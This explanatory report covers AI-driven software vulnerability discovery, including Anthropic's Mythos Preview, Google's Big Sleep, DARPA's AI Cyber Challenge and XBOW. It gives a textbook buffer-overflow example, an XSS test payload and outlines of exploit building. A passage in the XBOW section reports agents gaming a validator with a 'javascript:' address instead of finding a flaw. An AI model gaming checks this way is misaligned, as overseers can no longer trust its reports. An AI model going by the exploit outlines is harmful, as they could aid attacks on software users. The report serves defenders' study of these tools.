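# AI vulnerability discovery as a hazard trigger and its effect on software defense

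## What is vulnerability discovery, and how can it trigger AI safeguards?

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do what the software's owner did not permit, such as reading another person's files or taking over a server. Vulnerability discovery means finding such a flaw, whether or not anyone then shows how to use it. For decades human specialists did this work with tools they wrote themselves, and AI models now do it too. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reported that a model from the AI developer Anthropic had found thousands of vulnerabilities within weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

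People who maintain software want findings like these because they cannot repair a flaw they don't know about. AI developers also treat a model's ability to produce them as a warning sign. Many developers have published safety frameworks, which set out in advance how a company will handle dangerous abilities in its models. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Most such measures are still voluntary. Nearly all the frameworks from members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, mention the discovery of unknown flaws in their thresholds for cyberattacks. Following one flaw from beginning to end shows why the same ability can seem both useful and dangerous.

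### A missing check in a photo viewer

Suppose someone has written a photo viewer in C, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand. Image files can carry a caption, and this invented function reads it:

```c
void read_caption(FILE *file) {
    char caption[64];                     /* room for 64 bytes */
    unsigned length = read_number(file);  /* length given in the file */
    fread(caption, 1, length, file);      /* copy that many bytes */
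    show(caption, length);
}
```

Whoever made the image file chose the number in `length`, and the function never compares it with 64. A file with a 500-byte caption makes the viewer write 436 bytes past the end of the array, overwriting whatever else the program stores there. MITRE, the American nonprofit that maintains the standard catalogue of software weaknesses, calls this an out-of-bounds write and ranked it fifth in its *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025). It is a memory-safety flaw, meaning that a program reads or writes memory it should not access.

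One way to find such a flaw is fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of unusual inputs and watching for crashes. A fuzzer that altered bytes in sample photos would eventually raise the caption length, and the viewer would probably crash. Fuzzing costs little to run and rarely raises a false alarm, because a crash is direct evidence of a bug. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) credits OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service for open-source software (software whose code anyone may read), with finding tens of thousands of bugs since 2016.

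But a fuzzer only finds bugs that its inputs reach. FFmpeg, a video library that nearly every large video service relies on, contained a vulnerability for 16 years that appears only when a single frame has 65,536 separately coded slices, while real video uses a handful. According to Carlini and colleagues, every fuzzer and human reviewer had missed it before Anthropic's model, Claude Mythos Preview, found it. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* describes a similar case in GStreamer, a media framework in which a GitHub researcher found 29 new vulnerabilities in December 2024, even though it had long been enrolled in OSS-Fuzz.

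The other old method is code review, which means reading the source and reasoning about what could go wrong. A reviewer would spot the missing comparison above in seconds, but it would be harder to spot in a real program, where the length might pass through a dozen functions first. Reviewers can also find logic flaws that don't cause a crash, such as a login page that admits visitors without a password.

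AI models look for bugs by both reading code and running it. Carlini and colleagues put a program and its source code in an isolated container, asked the model in a short paragraph to find a vulnerability, and left it to work. The model read the code, formed a guess, ran the program to test it, and repeated the process. To stop many copies of the model from finding the same bug, the team pointed each copy at a different file, starting with the files the model had ranked most likely to contain something interesting.

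At this point the finder suspects that a particular line of code is flawed. That information is about equally useful for repairing the viewer and for attacking its users, and nobody else has it. The flaw is a zero-day, a vulnerability for which the maintainers have no fix yet, usually because they don't know about it.

### From a crash to control

The finder must then confirm the suspicion with a proof of concept, which is an input or program that demonstrates the flaw, often by causing a crash. Here it would be a photo with a 500-byte caption. The maintainer gains most from it, because anyone on the project can open the photo to see the crash, then open it again after the repair to check whether the repair worked. An attacker gains very little from being able to crash a stranger's photo viewer.

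On a server, the same kind of crash can be an attack in itself, so even a proof of concept can be harmful. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an outsider repeatedly crash machines over the network.

An exploit is a program or sequence of inputs that uses a vulnerability to gain access or control. The memory near the caption holds the address of the instruction the viewer will run when the function ends. An attacker who chooses the extra 436 bytes carefully can replace that address and so decide what the computer does next. Modern systems make this harder. A compiler can place a secret value (a "stack canary") in front of the address and have the program halt if the value changes. The operating system can load code at random locations so that an attacker does not know which address to use. A hardened target is an up-to-date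 system with strong protections of this kind switched on, and breaking into one often takes two or more vulnerabilities in combination.

FreeBSD, an operating system common on servers, had a flaw similar to the photo viewer's. For 17 years its file-sharing service copied up to 400 bytes from the network into a space with room for 96. Mythos Preview found the flaw and, with no human help after the first request, wrote an exploit that gave anyone on the internet complete control of the machine. Carlini and colleagues write that from the source code alone, they might have assumed a canary would block the attack and dismissed the flaw as unexploitable. The attempt to build an exploit revealed that the compiler setting protected only functions with arrays of characters, and this array held integers.

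Defenders can therefore use exploits to decide which of a hundred crashes to fix first. But attackers gain the most from an exploit, because the maintainer of the photo viewer can fix the bug from the proof of concept, or even from the line number, without learning how to take over a user's computer.

### Report, patch and installation

Well-meaning finders usually follow coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the maintainer privately, allow time for a fix, and then publish the flaw. CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* divides the process into discovery, reporting, validation and prioritization, remediation, public awareness, and deployment, with no phase for writing an exploit. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), which American, British, Dutch and Japanese agencies wrote together, similarly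 advises that researchers exploit a flaw only as far as they must to confirm it. It describes an ideal report as having a minimal proof of concept, a write-up and an assessment of the impact. Some organizations pay for reports, an arrangement known as a bug bounty.

Anthropic has described one such report to Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. Three researchers checked the flaw in turn, then filed a description and a patch (a code change that removes a vulnerability) written by Anthropic's model Claude. By the time they had finished, Claude had produced fifty more inputs that crashed Firefox.

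While the report is private, the finder and the maintainer know about the flaw but users do not. People disagree about how long this should last. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for zero-days, allows 90 days for a fix, plus 30 days for users to install it if the fix comes in time. OpenAI sets no fixed deadline by default, which is easier on developers. CISA warns that a long embargo does not necessarily lower the risk, since an attacker may find the same flaw independently and each extra person who knows about it can leak it.

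For the photo viewer the patch is one line, placed before the copy:

```c
if (length > 64) return;
```

The maintainer releases the patch, and the flaw receives a CVE number, a standard identifier for a publicly disclosed vulnerability. Administrators now know what to update, but attackers can compare the old code with the new and see exactly which check was missing. The zero-day has become an N-day, a vulnerability that is publicly known, usually fixed, and still present on every system that has not been updated. Carlini and colleagues consider N-days in some ways more dangerous than zero-days, since "the patch itself is a roadmap to the bug." Releasing the patch without mentioning the security hole doesn't solve the problem, because users are then much less likely to install it.

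A patch protects users only once it is installed, which can take a long time. Willis (2025), writing for Project Zero, describes an earlier delay, before users have anything to install. If the caption code sits in a library that a phone maker builds into its own product, the library's patch doesn't protect phone owners until the phone maker ships it. To shorten that delay, Project Zero began a trial in which it announces, within about a week of reporting a flaw, which product is affected and when the deadline falls, but withholds all technical details. Google applies the same policy to flaws reported by Big Sleep, its AI bug finder. The idea is that phone makers can prepare while attackers learn almost nothing, because some information about a flaw helps one side much more than the other.

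AI has made the early steps fast but not the late ones. On November 2, 2026, Anthropic (2026) listed 37,966 candidate findings from its models in open-source software. A candidate can be any distinct crash or hunch, so it may not be a real vulnerability. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the candidates and confirmed 6,009 as real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 to maintainers, some of them without outside review, and knew of patches for 629. Many of the reports were recent, so maintainers had not necessarily ignored the rest. Still, thousands of findings are now at the stage where a few people know of a flaw and nobody has repaired it, and Anthropic does not know how many users have installed the patches that exist.

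### Measure, trigger and response

A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, at which an AI developer commits to further tests or safeguards. Developers could instead base thresholds on the computing power that went into a model, which is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger, or on the risk of serious harm, which matters most but is very hard to estimate. The Frontier Model Forum finds that most companies use ability for cyberattack thresholds, as a compromise between the two.

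"The threshold" is three decisions, though people often talk about it as one. A company can make each of them well or badly, independently of the others.

The company has to choose which ability to measure. Suppose it gives a new model a hundred programs, each with a planted flaw like the one in the photo viewer. It could count the flaws the model locates, the proofs of concept it produces, or the exploits that work. A model may be much better at one of these abilities than at another.

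The company then has to choose the hazard trigger, which is the ability or event, named in a threshold or rule, that sets off safeguards or restrictions. It must decide whether thirty successes out of a hundred are alarming or only ninety, whether it matters that the targets are hardened, and whether it matters that a beginner could get the same result as an expert. A test by Carlini and colleagues shows how much the choice of trigger matters. They ran three Anthropic models on open-source programs and graded the worst crash from each attempt on a five-step scale, from a basic crash to complete control. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 each caused well over a hundred crashes on the lowest two steps and one on the third. Mythos Preview caused 595 on the lowest two steps and took complete control of ten targets. All three models would have set off a trigger at the bottom of the scale,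 but only Mythos Preview would have set off one at the top. Many frameworks define the trigger more vaguely, as "significant" or "meaningful" help to attackers, and leave the company to judge what qualifies.

What the company does next is the response, and here the range is wide:

- It can run more tests, which no user will notice.
- It can tighten security around the model's parameters so that nobody steals them. Users will not notice this either.
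- It can train the model to refuse certain requests, or have automated filters block them. This affects everyone who sends such a request, for whatever reason.
- It can set up trusted access, a program that gives vetted users a model with fewer security-related restrictions. The cost then falls on defenders who have not been vetted, or cannot be.
- It can decline to release the model at all.

Some of these options are unavailable if the company wants to publish an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download. The company cannot control who uses such a model, and users can train it to stop refusing requests.

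The conflict between safety and defense arises from how a company responds when its model passes a discovery threshold. If the company responds only with more tests and tighter security, every defender can carry on as before. The conflict arises when the company restricts what the model will answer. A volunteer who maintains the photo viewer and a criminal who wants to break into its users' computers might both ask the model to check the same function for memory errors, and the correct answer would be the same for both. A filter that sees only the request and the answer has little basis for telling them apart, so a restriction meant for the criminal can easily stop the volunteer.

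Safeguards prompted by concern about one capability can also restrict access to others. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, write that Anthropic was most concerned about Mythos Preview's skill at turning vulnerabilities into complete attacks, more than its skill at finding them. This was one of the main reasons the company first gave the model only to a limited group of industry partners and open-source developers, under the name Project Glasswing. Maintainers outside the group therefore couldn't use Mythos Preview to find vulnerabilities either, such as a missing length check.

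## What did Big Sleep and DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge show?

Before Mythos Preview existed, two projects were already using AI to find software flaws for defenders. Google's Big Sleep is an AI agent, a language model that works through a task in many steps with software tools. It searches for vulnerabilities in code that Google and many others use, and it grew out of an attempt to measure models' offensive skill. DARPA, a research agency of the US Defense Department, ran the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) from 2023 to 2025 as a contest for systems that find and repair flaws without human help. Both projects needed the ability that safety frameworks treat as a warning sign.

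### From measuring offense to finding bugs

In 2024 Meta published CyberSecEval 2, a set of tests that included finding and triggering memory-safety flaws in small programs. Language models did badly on it. Glazunov and Brand (2024), two researchers at Google's Project Zero, suspected that the test understated what the models could do. The model received a whole source file and had to answer with one string that would crash the program, without reasoning in writing or trying anything out. Glazunov and Brand built Project Naptime to let a model work as human bug hunters do, by making a guess, testing it, and guessing again.

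Naptime gives the model four tools:

- A code browser shows the source of any function and the places that refer to it.
- A Python interpreter does exact calculations and builds complicated inputs.
- A debugger runs the program on an input and can pause it so that the model can inspect its state.
- A reporter lets the model give up or announce success. After an announcement, a separate program checks whether the target really crashed.

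Glazunov and Brand compiled each target with AddressSanitizer, a tool that halts a program when it accesses memory improperly, so an overflow that might otherwise cause damage unnoticed would crash the program. They also gave the model up to 20 separate attempts, because models were poor at pursuing several ideas in a single attempt.

On the buffer overflow tests, GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 0.05 in Meta's paper to a perfect 1.00. It reached only 0.20 with twenty attempts and no tools, so most of the gain came from the new setup. On a harder set of memory-corruption tests, the best score rose from 0.24 to 0.76. Some of those tests had an easy crash that their designers hadn't intended, and the best score was 0.58 after it was removed.

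The choice of test matters to any company that sets a capability threshold, because GPT-4 Turbo would have looked harmless on Meta's version and skilled on Google's. Glazunov and Brand warned that limited testing could cause people to overlook a breakthrough, though they didn't think one had come yet. Every puzzle contained a bug, whereas much of real security research is working out where to look.

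### The SQLite flaw of 2024

Big Sleep, which Google's Project Zero and Google DeepMind developed from Naptime, avoided some of that difficulty by using variant analysis, the search for flaws similar to one already fixed. When maintainers fix a flaw, the same mistake often remains elsewhere in the code. Project Zero had seen attackers repeatedly exploit such variants, which fuzzing was failing to catch. An earlier fix also gives a language model a much easier starting point than an instruction to find something wrong in a large program.

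In 2024 the team tried this on SQLite, a widely used open-source database engine. They collected recent changes to its code, removed the trivial ones, and gave the agent the description and text of each remaining change. The agent, which ran on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, then looked for related problems still in the code.

SQLite numbers the columns of a table from zero upward but uses −1 for a row's built-in identifier. One function did not allow for that. In simplified form:

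```c
int slots[7];
int i = column - 1;    /* column can be -1, so i can be -2 */
slots[i] = term;       /* writes in front of the array */
```

This function wrote before the start of its array, not past the end as the photo viewer did. In the team's tests, the stray write damaged a pointer that the program used moments later, and the team judged the flaw likely to be exploitable.

Running the program helped the agent find the flaw as well as prove it. The agent started with a vague suspicion about a different part of the code and ran a modified version of an existing test, which failed because the build lacked a module. It looked for a substitute among SQLite's built-in features, picked `generate_series`, and wrote a query around it. The program crashed in a function the agent hadn't been targeting. After that, the agent's explanations became much more precise, and it ended with a one-line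 proof of concept: `SELECT * FROM generate_series(1,10,1) WHERE ROWID = 1`.

SQLite's developers fixed the flaw on the day they received the report, before it had reached an official release, so no users were at risk. The Big Sleep team then tried to find it again by fuzzing and failed after 150 hours of processor time, even though the fuzzer's sample inputs contained the right keywords. The team believed this was the first public case of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable memory-safety flaw in widely used software. They called the results highly experimental and thought a fuzzer built for the target would probably do at least as well.

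### A flaw that attackers already knew?

The following July, Google announced in *A summer of security* (Walker, 2025) that Big Sleep had discovered another SQLite flaw, CVE-2025-6965, which was "known only to threat actors" and at risk of exploitation. Walker, Google's president of global affairs, believed this was the first time an AI agent had directly foiled an attempt to exploit a vulnerability in the wild.

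In The Record's *Google says ‘Big Sleep’ AI tool found bug hackers planned to use*, a Google spokesperson said the company's threat analysts had found traces of attackers preparing to use a zero-day but could not tell which flaw it was. The analysts passed the clues to colleagues, who used Big Sleep to isolate the flaw.

If Google's account is right, this is about the best case for defensive discovery. Attackers already knew about the flaw, so its discovery told them nothing new and deprived them of a way to attack. It is unclear how much of the account anyone outside Google can check.

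The flaw is real and publicly documented in CIRCL's *CVE-2025-6965 (GCVE-0-2025-6965)* (2025). In versions before 3.50.2, a mismatch between two counts in a database query could corrupt memory. The record links to the fix, which became public in late June 2025, more than two weeks before Walker's announcement. Google's entry names the finder as Vlad Stolyarov, one of its threat analysts, "with assistance from Google Big Sleep." That is a smaller role for the agent than Walker described, and it fits the spokesperson's account better.

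Walker called the flaw critical, but Google's entry in the public record scores it 7.2 out of 10, which counts as high. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-6965* also rates it below critical, because an attacker must already be able to submit complex database queries and Red Hat knew of no evidence that the flaw let anyone run their own code.

Nobody outside Google can test its claim that attackers were close to using the flaw. Google would not name the attackers or describe the clues. It also refused to give technical details to SecurityWeek, whose *Google Says AI Agent Thwarted Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability* found no reports of anyone exploiting SQLite flaws in real attacks. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-6965* (2025) shows that the exploitation field in the flaw's record was "none" on the day the record came out. By April 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA had changed that to a proof of concept, which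 still isn't an attack. None of this contradicts Google, since an attack stopped in time leaves no victims. But the public evidence would look the same if the attackers had never been close to using the flaw, or had been working on a different one.

### Big Sleep against a fuzzer

Big Sleep's latest results are easier to check. Groß (2026), in *Fuzzers vs. AI*, compared it with Fuzzilli, a fuzzer that Project Zero built for JavaScript engines, the parts of browsers that run websites' code. Both tools test new code in V8, the engine in Google's Chrome browser. Fuzzilli runs continuously, while Big Sleep reviews the latest changes once a day and writes a proof of concept for each bug it finds. The counts cover April to September 2026:

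| Reports | Fuzzilli | Big Sleep |
|---|---|---|
| All bugs | 316 | 441 |
| Classed as vulnerabilities | 178 | 95 |
| Vulnerabilities that led to a fix, without duplicates | 37 | 45 |

The tool with the better result changes from row to row, which is a good reason to distrust any single number for an AI bug finder. Many of Big Sleep's early reports concerned configuration problems with little effect on security. Many of Fuzzilli's vulnerability reports were probably duplicates of the same flaw with slightly different crash signatures. Anyone can run the searches behind the first two rows in Chrome's public bug tracker, but the third row takes more work to reproduce.

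The team's 2024 expectation that a specialized fuzzer would do at least as well no longer holds for V8, but the fuzzer is still useful. Only 25% of the specific bugs overlapped in the six-month comparison. Groß thought that method understated the overlap, and separate experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023 put it at about 60%. At either figure, a substantial share of the flaws could be found by only one of the two methods, and he recommends using both. He did not compare their costs per bug because Google had not tuned either system for cost.

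Chrome's developers have fixed flaws quickly as well as finding them. The two versions released in June 2026 fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 versions combined (1,036), according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Google* (2026). Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes how the Chrome team uses Gemini to find flaws, sort them and write patches. Big Sleep's share of the total is unclear. Google has unusual advantages because it runs the bug finder, employs the engineers who fix the browser, and ships the updates, while Anthropic has to rely on outside maintainers to fix what its models find in open-source software.

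### A contest with points for repair

DARPA's contest offers a different kind of evidence, because seven rival systems worked on the same code and their designs are now public. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the final from the systems' code, the organizers' database and discussions with the teams. The authors include the leader of the winning team and employees of one of the organizers, so they know the contest well but aren't neutral.

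Forty-two teams entered, and seven reached the final in August 2025. Their systems ran for about 143 hours without human intervention, each with up to $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for language models. The organizers planted flaws in copies of real open-source projects, such as the download tool curl and the network analyzer Wireshark. They wrote most of the flaws by hand, taking inspiration from old N-days (already disclosed vulnerabilities), so that a model couldn't just reproduce the answer from its training data. Some tasks covered an entire project and others a recent change to its code. Every scored project came with harnesses, small programs that pass a fuzzer's inputs to the code under test.

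Teams earned up to 2 points for a proof of concept, up to 6 for a patch, and up to 1 for correctly judging whether a supplied bug report was genuine. They could also earn a bonus for linking the proof, patch and report for the same flaw, but a wrong link turned the bonus into a penalty. All the basic scores fell over time, to half their value at the deadline.

Suppose the organizers had planted the photo viewer's missing length check. A system that immediately submitted a photo with a 500-byte caption would get 2 points. It would get 6 more for the one-line patch and another 4, half the sum of those two scores, for linking the photo to the patch. Only 2 of the 12 points would be for showing that the flaw exists. A system that did the same work at the last moment would get 6 points in total.

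Systems also lost points for inaccurate submissions. The organizers multiplied each task's score by 1 − (1 − *r*)⁴, where *r* is the share of a system's submissions that were accurate. The penalty is negligible at 90% accuracy, about 6% at 50%, and about 13% at 40%. The organizers wanted to discourage sending maintainers large numbers of worthless reports while leaving room for experiments.

AIxCC awarded teams points for triggering a crash and for repairing the flaw, but nothing extra for a working exploit. In DARPA's earlier Cyber Grand Challenge, which ended in 2016, teams' systems attacked one another with exploits as well as defending themselves.

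### How the systems combined fuzzing with language models

All seven teams ran many fuzzers in parallel, and most used language models to improve them. Fuzzers work better when they start from realistic inputs, so six teams had models read the harness and write short programs to generate them. When a fuzzer got stuck, such as at a check that random changes would never satisfy, some systems used a model to generate an input that would pass it.

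Five teams also had models look for flaws directly. Typically a model, often using conventional code-analysis tools, listed suspicious places in the code, and an agent then tried to write an input that would cause a crash at each one. An input that almost worked could go to the fuzzer, which might change a few bytes and produce the crash. The fuzzer's record of which code it had reached could also guide the model's next attempt.

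The teams differed a lot in how much they trusted the models. Trail of Bits, a New York security company, broke the work into fixed steps and used models only where older tools fell short. Theori, a team of American and South Korean researchers, let agents run most of the process. Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, used almost every technique available, including eight different patching agents so that one might succeed where another failed.

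To repair a bug, the systems had a model read the crash report and write a patch. They then rebuilt the program, reran the proof of concept and usually ran the project's own tests. If something failed, the model used that information to try again. Three teams sometimes wrote patches without a proof of concept, but they limited these because they had much less evidence that the patches were right.

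### Reliability decided the ranking

Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points, nearly 80% more than Trail of Bits in second place. Its main advantage was a system that kept running. Trail of Bits' system stopped showing activity after the third of seven phases, and Theori's after the fourth. Theori would have come second if fewer of its submissions had been wrong. Another system, Lacrosse, produced more than 1,200 proofs for a single flaw before it ran out of resources and crashed.

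Zhang and colleagues also tested how hard the planted flaws were to find. They ran an ordinary parallel fuzzer for up to six hours at a time, only on harnesses that could reach a flaw. It found 34 of the 63 flaws, including 30 of the 40 in C code but only 4 of the 23 in Java. The contest systems found 22 flaws that this fuzzer missed. Some of these required a valid PDF or spreadsheet as input, and others lay behind compression or text encodings that a model could work out from the code.

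The systems found 54 planted flaws in total, about 32 of which a plain fuzzer could have found under good conditions. The contest is therefore weaker evidence of a new discovery ability than the headline number suggests. Language models clearly helped, particularly in Java, but a system that reliably applied basic techniques would have ranked in the top three.

Repair was less dependable than the scores suggest. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues gave proofs of the planted flaws to Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, running on an early-2025 model. Its patches for 53 flaws passed every automatic check, but human reviewers rejected the patches for 20 of those flaws. Some of the rejected patches stopped the crash without removing its cause, for example by limiting how many times a faulty loop could run. Others changed the program's behavior in ways its tests didn't cover. The contest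 systems made such mistakes too, though most did so less often. About 84% of Team Atlanta's patches were correct, compared with 32% of Theori's.

### What the final's numbers count

Carney, who managed the program, announced in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge* that competitors had found 54 of 70 planted flaws and patched 43. The contest's administrator later determined that there were only 63 planted flaws, so some sources give 77% found and others 86%. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) has the corrected figures, but DARPA's podcast *AIxCC* (2025), released that September, still used 70.

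| | Share of 70 | Share of 63 | Share of the 54 found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54 found | 77% | 86% | |
| 43 patched | 61% | 68% | 80% |

The teams patched 68% of all planted flaws, as the editor's note on DARPA's announcement makes clear, and 80% of the ones they found. In the same announcement, DARPA mistakenly writes that they patched 68% "of the vulnerabilities identified," which understates the result. In the 2024 semifinal, systems found 22 of 59 planted flaws and patched 15, or 68% of those found, so they improved at both finding and patching flaws over the following year.

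Submitting a patch took 45 minutes on average, down from two hours in the semifinal. Carney defined the widely quoted figure of $152 as the cost per successful task, where a task could be a proof, a patch, a verdict on a report or a correct link between them. It is not the cost of finding and fixing one vulnerability. The teams spent about $359,000 altogether, or roughly $5,000 for each of the 72 flaws they found, planted or real. That is far more than $152, though it is too high as an estimate for a single system because seven systems were searching the same code.

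The systems also found real flaws in addition to the ones planted for the competition. DARPA counted 18 of these, 6 in C and 12 in Java, and 11 patches, all for Java. Project maintainers had independently found and fixed one of the C flaws. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws, 12 of which the systems had patched. Most of the flaws they describe make a program stop with an error or run out of memory, and only two are buffer overflows. The flaws are worth fixing, but most would give an attacker much less than control of a computer.

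### Real projects after the contest

DARPA then set aside $1.4 million for finalists who used their systems on important real software, which removed some of the contest's artificial conditions. Each team could earn up to $10,000 per project and $200,000 in total. When the work ended in March 2026, the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and SQLite, and DARPA had paid them $830,000, according to the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive.

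The teams had to change their systems first. The contest had required data for a scoring program, but maintainers needed reports that people could read. Real software also took a wider range of inputs than the contest software. Companies that run critical infrastructure were slow to accept help. Some thought their own security staff were enough, and others could not get permission. Theori had signed agreements with fewer than five of them. Trail of Bits had more success with medical devices, where it worked with the US health department and, according to one of its engineers, helped fix many flaws.

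The AI Cyber Challenge showed that automated systems can often produce a patch within an hour when they have source code, a harness and a proof of concept. It could not show whether maintainers would accept those patches or users would install them. It also did not show that AI bug finders naturally favor defense. The teams built patching agents because a patch was worth three times as much as a proof of concept, and a contest that rewarded exploits would presumably have produced better exploits.

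The AI Cyber Challenge gave a strong reason to treat discovery and repair as linked. Four planted flaws in PDFBox, a Java library for PDF files, went unpatched because no system had triggered them. A safeguard that stops a model from finding flaws usually prevents automated repair too. But finding a flaw doesn't guarantee an automated fix. Several teams found seven flaws in Apache POI, another Java library, and fixed none of them. Outside a contest, a maintainer could still use such a finding to write the patch by hand.

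### What attackers could take from the same tools

DARPA required the finalists to publish their systems as open-source software before they could collect their prize money. Four systems came out on the day DARPA announced the results, and all seven were public by September 2025. Trail of Bits also released a version of its system, Buttercup, that runs on a laptop. Volunteer maintainers can now use the tools without asking anyone's permission, and so can attackers. An attacker could delete the patching code and use the rest to produce crashing inputs, often with an explanation of the cause, but not finished exploits.

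Two of the skills, finding flaws in recent code changes and variant analysis, seem particularly useful for attack. Fifteen of the 22 flaws that the systems found and plain fuzzing missed were in tasks about a recent code change. A security patch is also a code change, so the same skill could probably help attackers exploit N-days. Google Project Zero chose variant analysis for Big Sleep partly because attackers were already doing it by hand and finding it worth the effort.

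Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their findings could help people build malicious tools. They answer that the systems repair flaws as well as find them, so defenders can fix the flaws before attackers use them. That is true only if a maintainer runs the system and acts on the results. For code already on millions of machines, an attacker with the same tool can search for the same flaws and doesn't have to wait for anyone to install a patch.

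Defenders are more likely to have an advantage with new code. The 2024 SQLite flaw never reached an official release, so an attacker who found it could not have used it against people running released versions. Maintainers can keep preventing such exposure by checking every change before release, which Big Sleep's daily review of V8 tries to do. Checking new changes does not address the old flaws that make up much of the present backlog.

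Attackers started using AI without waiting for DARPA's code. *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns* (Axios, 2026) reports that Google had traced a zero-day exploit to AI assistance by May 2026. *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) describes attackers using frameworks of several AI agents to speed up intrusions. These cases show that attackers want such tools, but not how much the contest systems would help them.

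The published systems are also incomplete because they relied mainly on commercial models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Only one team used an open-source model that it had fine-tuned itself. If those companies block requests to find vulnerabilities, Buttercup will work less well for both criminals and volunteer maintainers. Either group could switch to an open-weight model and accept any loss of ability.

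## What does XBOW show about finding flaws in live systems?

Big Sleep and the AI Cyber Challenge systems could read the code they were searching, but someone breaking into a company's website usually can't. Companies hire penetration testers to attack their running systems under similar conditions and report what worked. XBOW, a startup that Oege de Moor founded in 2024 after leading a research division at GitHub, built an AI agent that does most of this work by itself.

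### Testing without the code

Suppose the photo viewer becomes a website where people upload photos with captions. A reviewer with the source could look up the function that displays captions. A tester outside the company sees only the finished pages, so they might upload a photo with this caption:

```html
<script>alert("test-4821")</script>
```

The site should display those characters as text. If a box reading "test-4821" pops up instead, the site has run a stranger's code in the visitor's browser. This flaw is called cross-site scripting, and an attacker could use it to act in the visitor's name. The test shows that the flaw works on the real site, with its actual settings and firewall, which a reviewer may not be able to determine from the code. But the tester learns only about pages they can reach, and the test runs while other people are using the system.

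Unlike reading open-source code, attacking someone else's website without permission is a crime in many countries, even if the attacker means well. Organizations that want outside testers therefore publish a scope, which lists the systems testers may attack and the methods they may use. HackerOne, a bug-bounty platform, hosts many of these programs. Pwnkit, a small toolmaker, found in its *2026-05-06 HackerOne Program Audit* (2026) that about half the public programs pay for flaws and only 29% use HackerOne's standard promise of legal protection. In the other programs, testers depend on each organization's own wording.

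### Choosing targets and attacking them

HackerOne lists hundreds of thousands of potential targets, more than XBOW had the resources to attack. XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* describes how the company narrowed them down. Language models and staff read the programs' rules to work out what was in scope. They sometimes misread the rules, and one program removed XBOW because its rules didn't allow automatic scanners. Software then scored the permitted sites on features such as login forms, firewalls and the number of reachable entry points. It also compared page content and screenshots to spot near-copies of the same site, since a flaw in one copy probably exists in the others.

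XBOW starts with a web address and sometimes a login. In *We Ran 1,060 Autonomous Attacks. Here's What the Industry Gets Wrong*, Ziegler (2026) explains that a coordinating program splits the job into hundreds of narrow tasks for short-lived agents. On the photo site, one agent might map the pages while another tries scripts in the caption box. Each agent starts fresh, so earlier mistakes don't build up. If one gets stuck on the fourth step of an attack, another can try a different route.

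Some of these attacks take many steps. In one, XBOW began with a low-severity flaw that made a server fetch addresses the attacker chose. It then exploited the server's image processing to return the contents of a private file as the colors of a picture one pixel high. After 48 steps, it had reconstructed the file byte by byte.

### Why the model doesn't judge its own findings

Few of the places where a flaw could be actually have one, so even an accurate model raises mostly false alarms. *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2025) illustrates this with a medical test for a rare disease, and the same arithmetic applies to websites. Suppose a model examines a million places, 100 of which have a flaw, and is right 99% of the time. It will flag 99 of the real flaws, but also 1% of the 999,900 places without one, which is 9,999 false alarms. Only about one report in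 a hundred will be true, and someone has to read them all.

A model can misread the results of its own attacks, so letting it run them doesn't reliably show whether a flaw is real. One agent seemed to have read a server's password file, but a quoting mistake had made it read the file on its own machine instead.

XBOW therefore asks the agent for evidence and has a fixed program check it, usually with no AI involved. The company calls these programs validators, and they work differently for different flaws:

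- For the caption flaw, the validator opens the page in an automated browser and looks for the pop-up box.
- If the agent claims it can send commands to a site's database, it must supply two requests, one telling the database to wait one second and the other five. The validator sends both and times the replies.
- If the owner cooperates, XBOW can hide a long random string where no outsider should be able to read it. An agent that returns the string has got in.

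Agents sometimes found it easier to fool a validator than to find a flaw. An early scripting check accepted any address that produced the box, so an agent submitted one beginning with `javascript:`, which makes the browser run code without contacting the target. The random string is much harder to fake, but obtaining it doesn't always prove a flaw, since some home file servers are designed to let users read every file. Flaws in a site's own rules, such as who may see whose orders, are also hard to validate.

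The false-alarm rate wasn't always zero, despite the title of Dolan-Gavitt's talk. In CyberScoop's *Is XBOW's success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?*, de Moor put it at 0 to 10%, depending on the type of flaw. Dolan-Gavitt acknowledged that models might eventually become reliable enough to check their own findings. According to Ziegler, XBOW still kept discovery and validation separate in March 2026.

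### First place on HackerOne

In June 2025 XBOW announced that its agent had reached the top of HackerOne's US ranking. By August it had also come first worldwide for the second quarter, according to Waisman (2025), in *XBOW on HackerOne*. XBOW had submitted nearly 1,060 reports by the June announcement, which gave this breakdown:

| Status | Reports |
|---|---|
| Resolved | 130 |
| Triaged (acknowledged but not resolved) | 303 |
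| Duplicate | 208 |
| Informative (no points gained or lost) | 209 |
| Not applicable | 36 |
| New or awaiting review | 158 |

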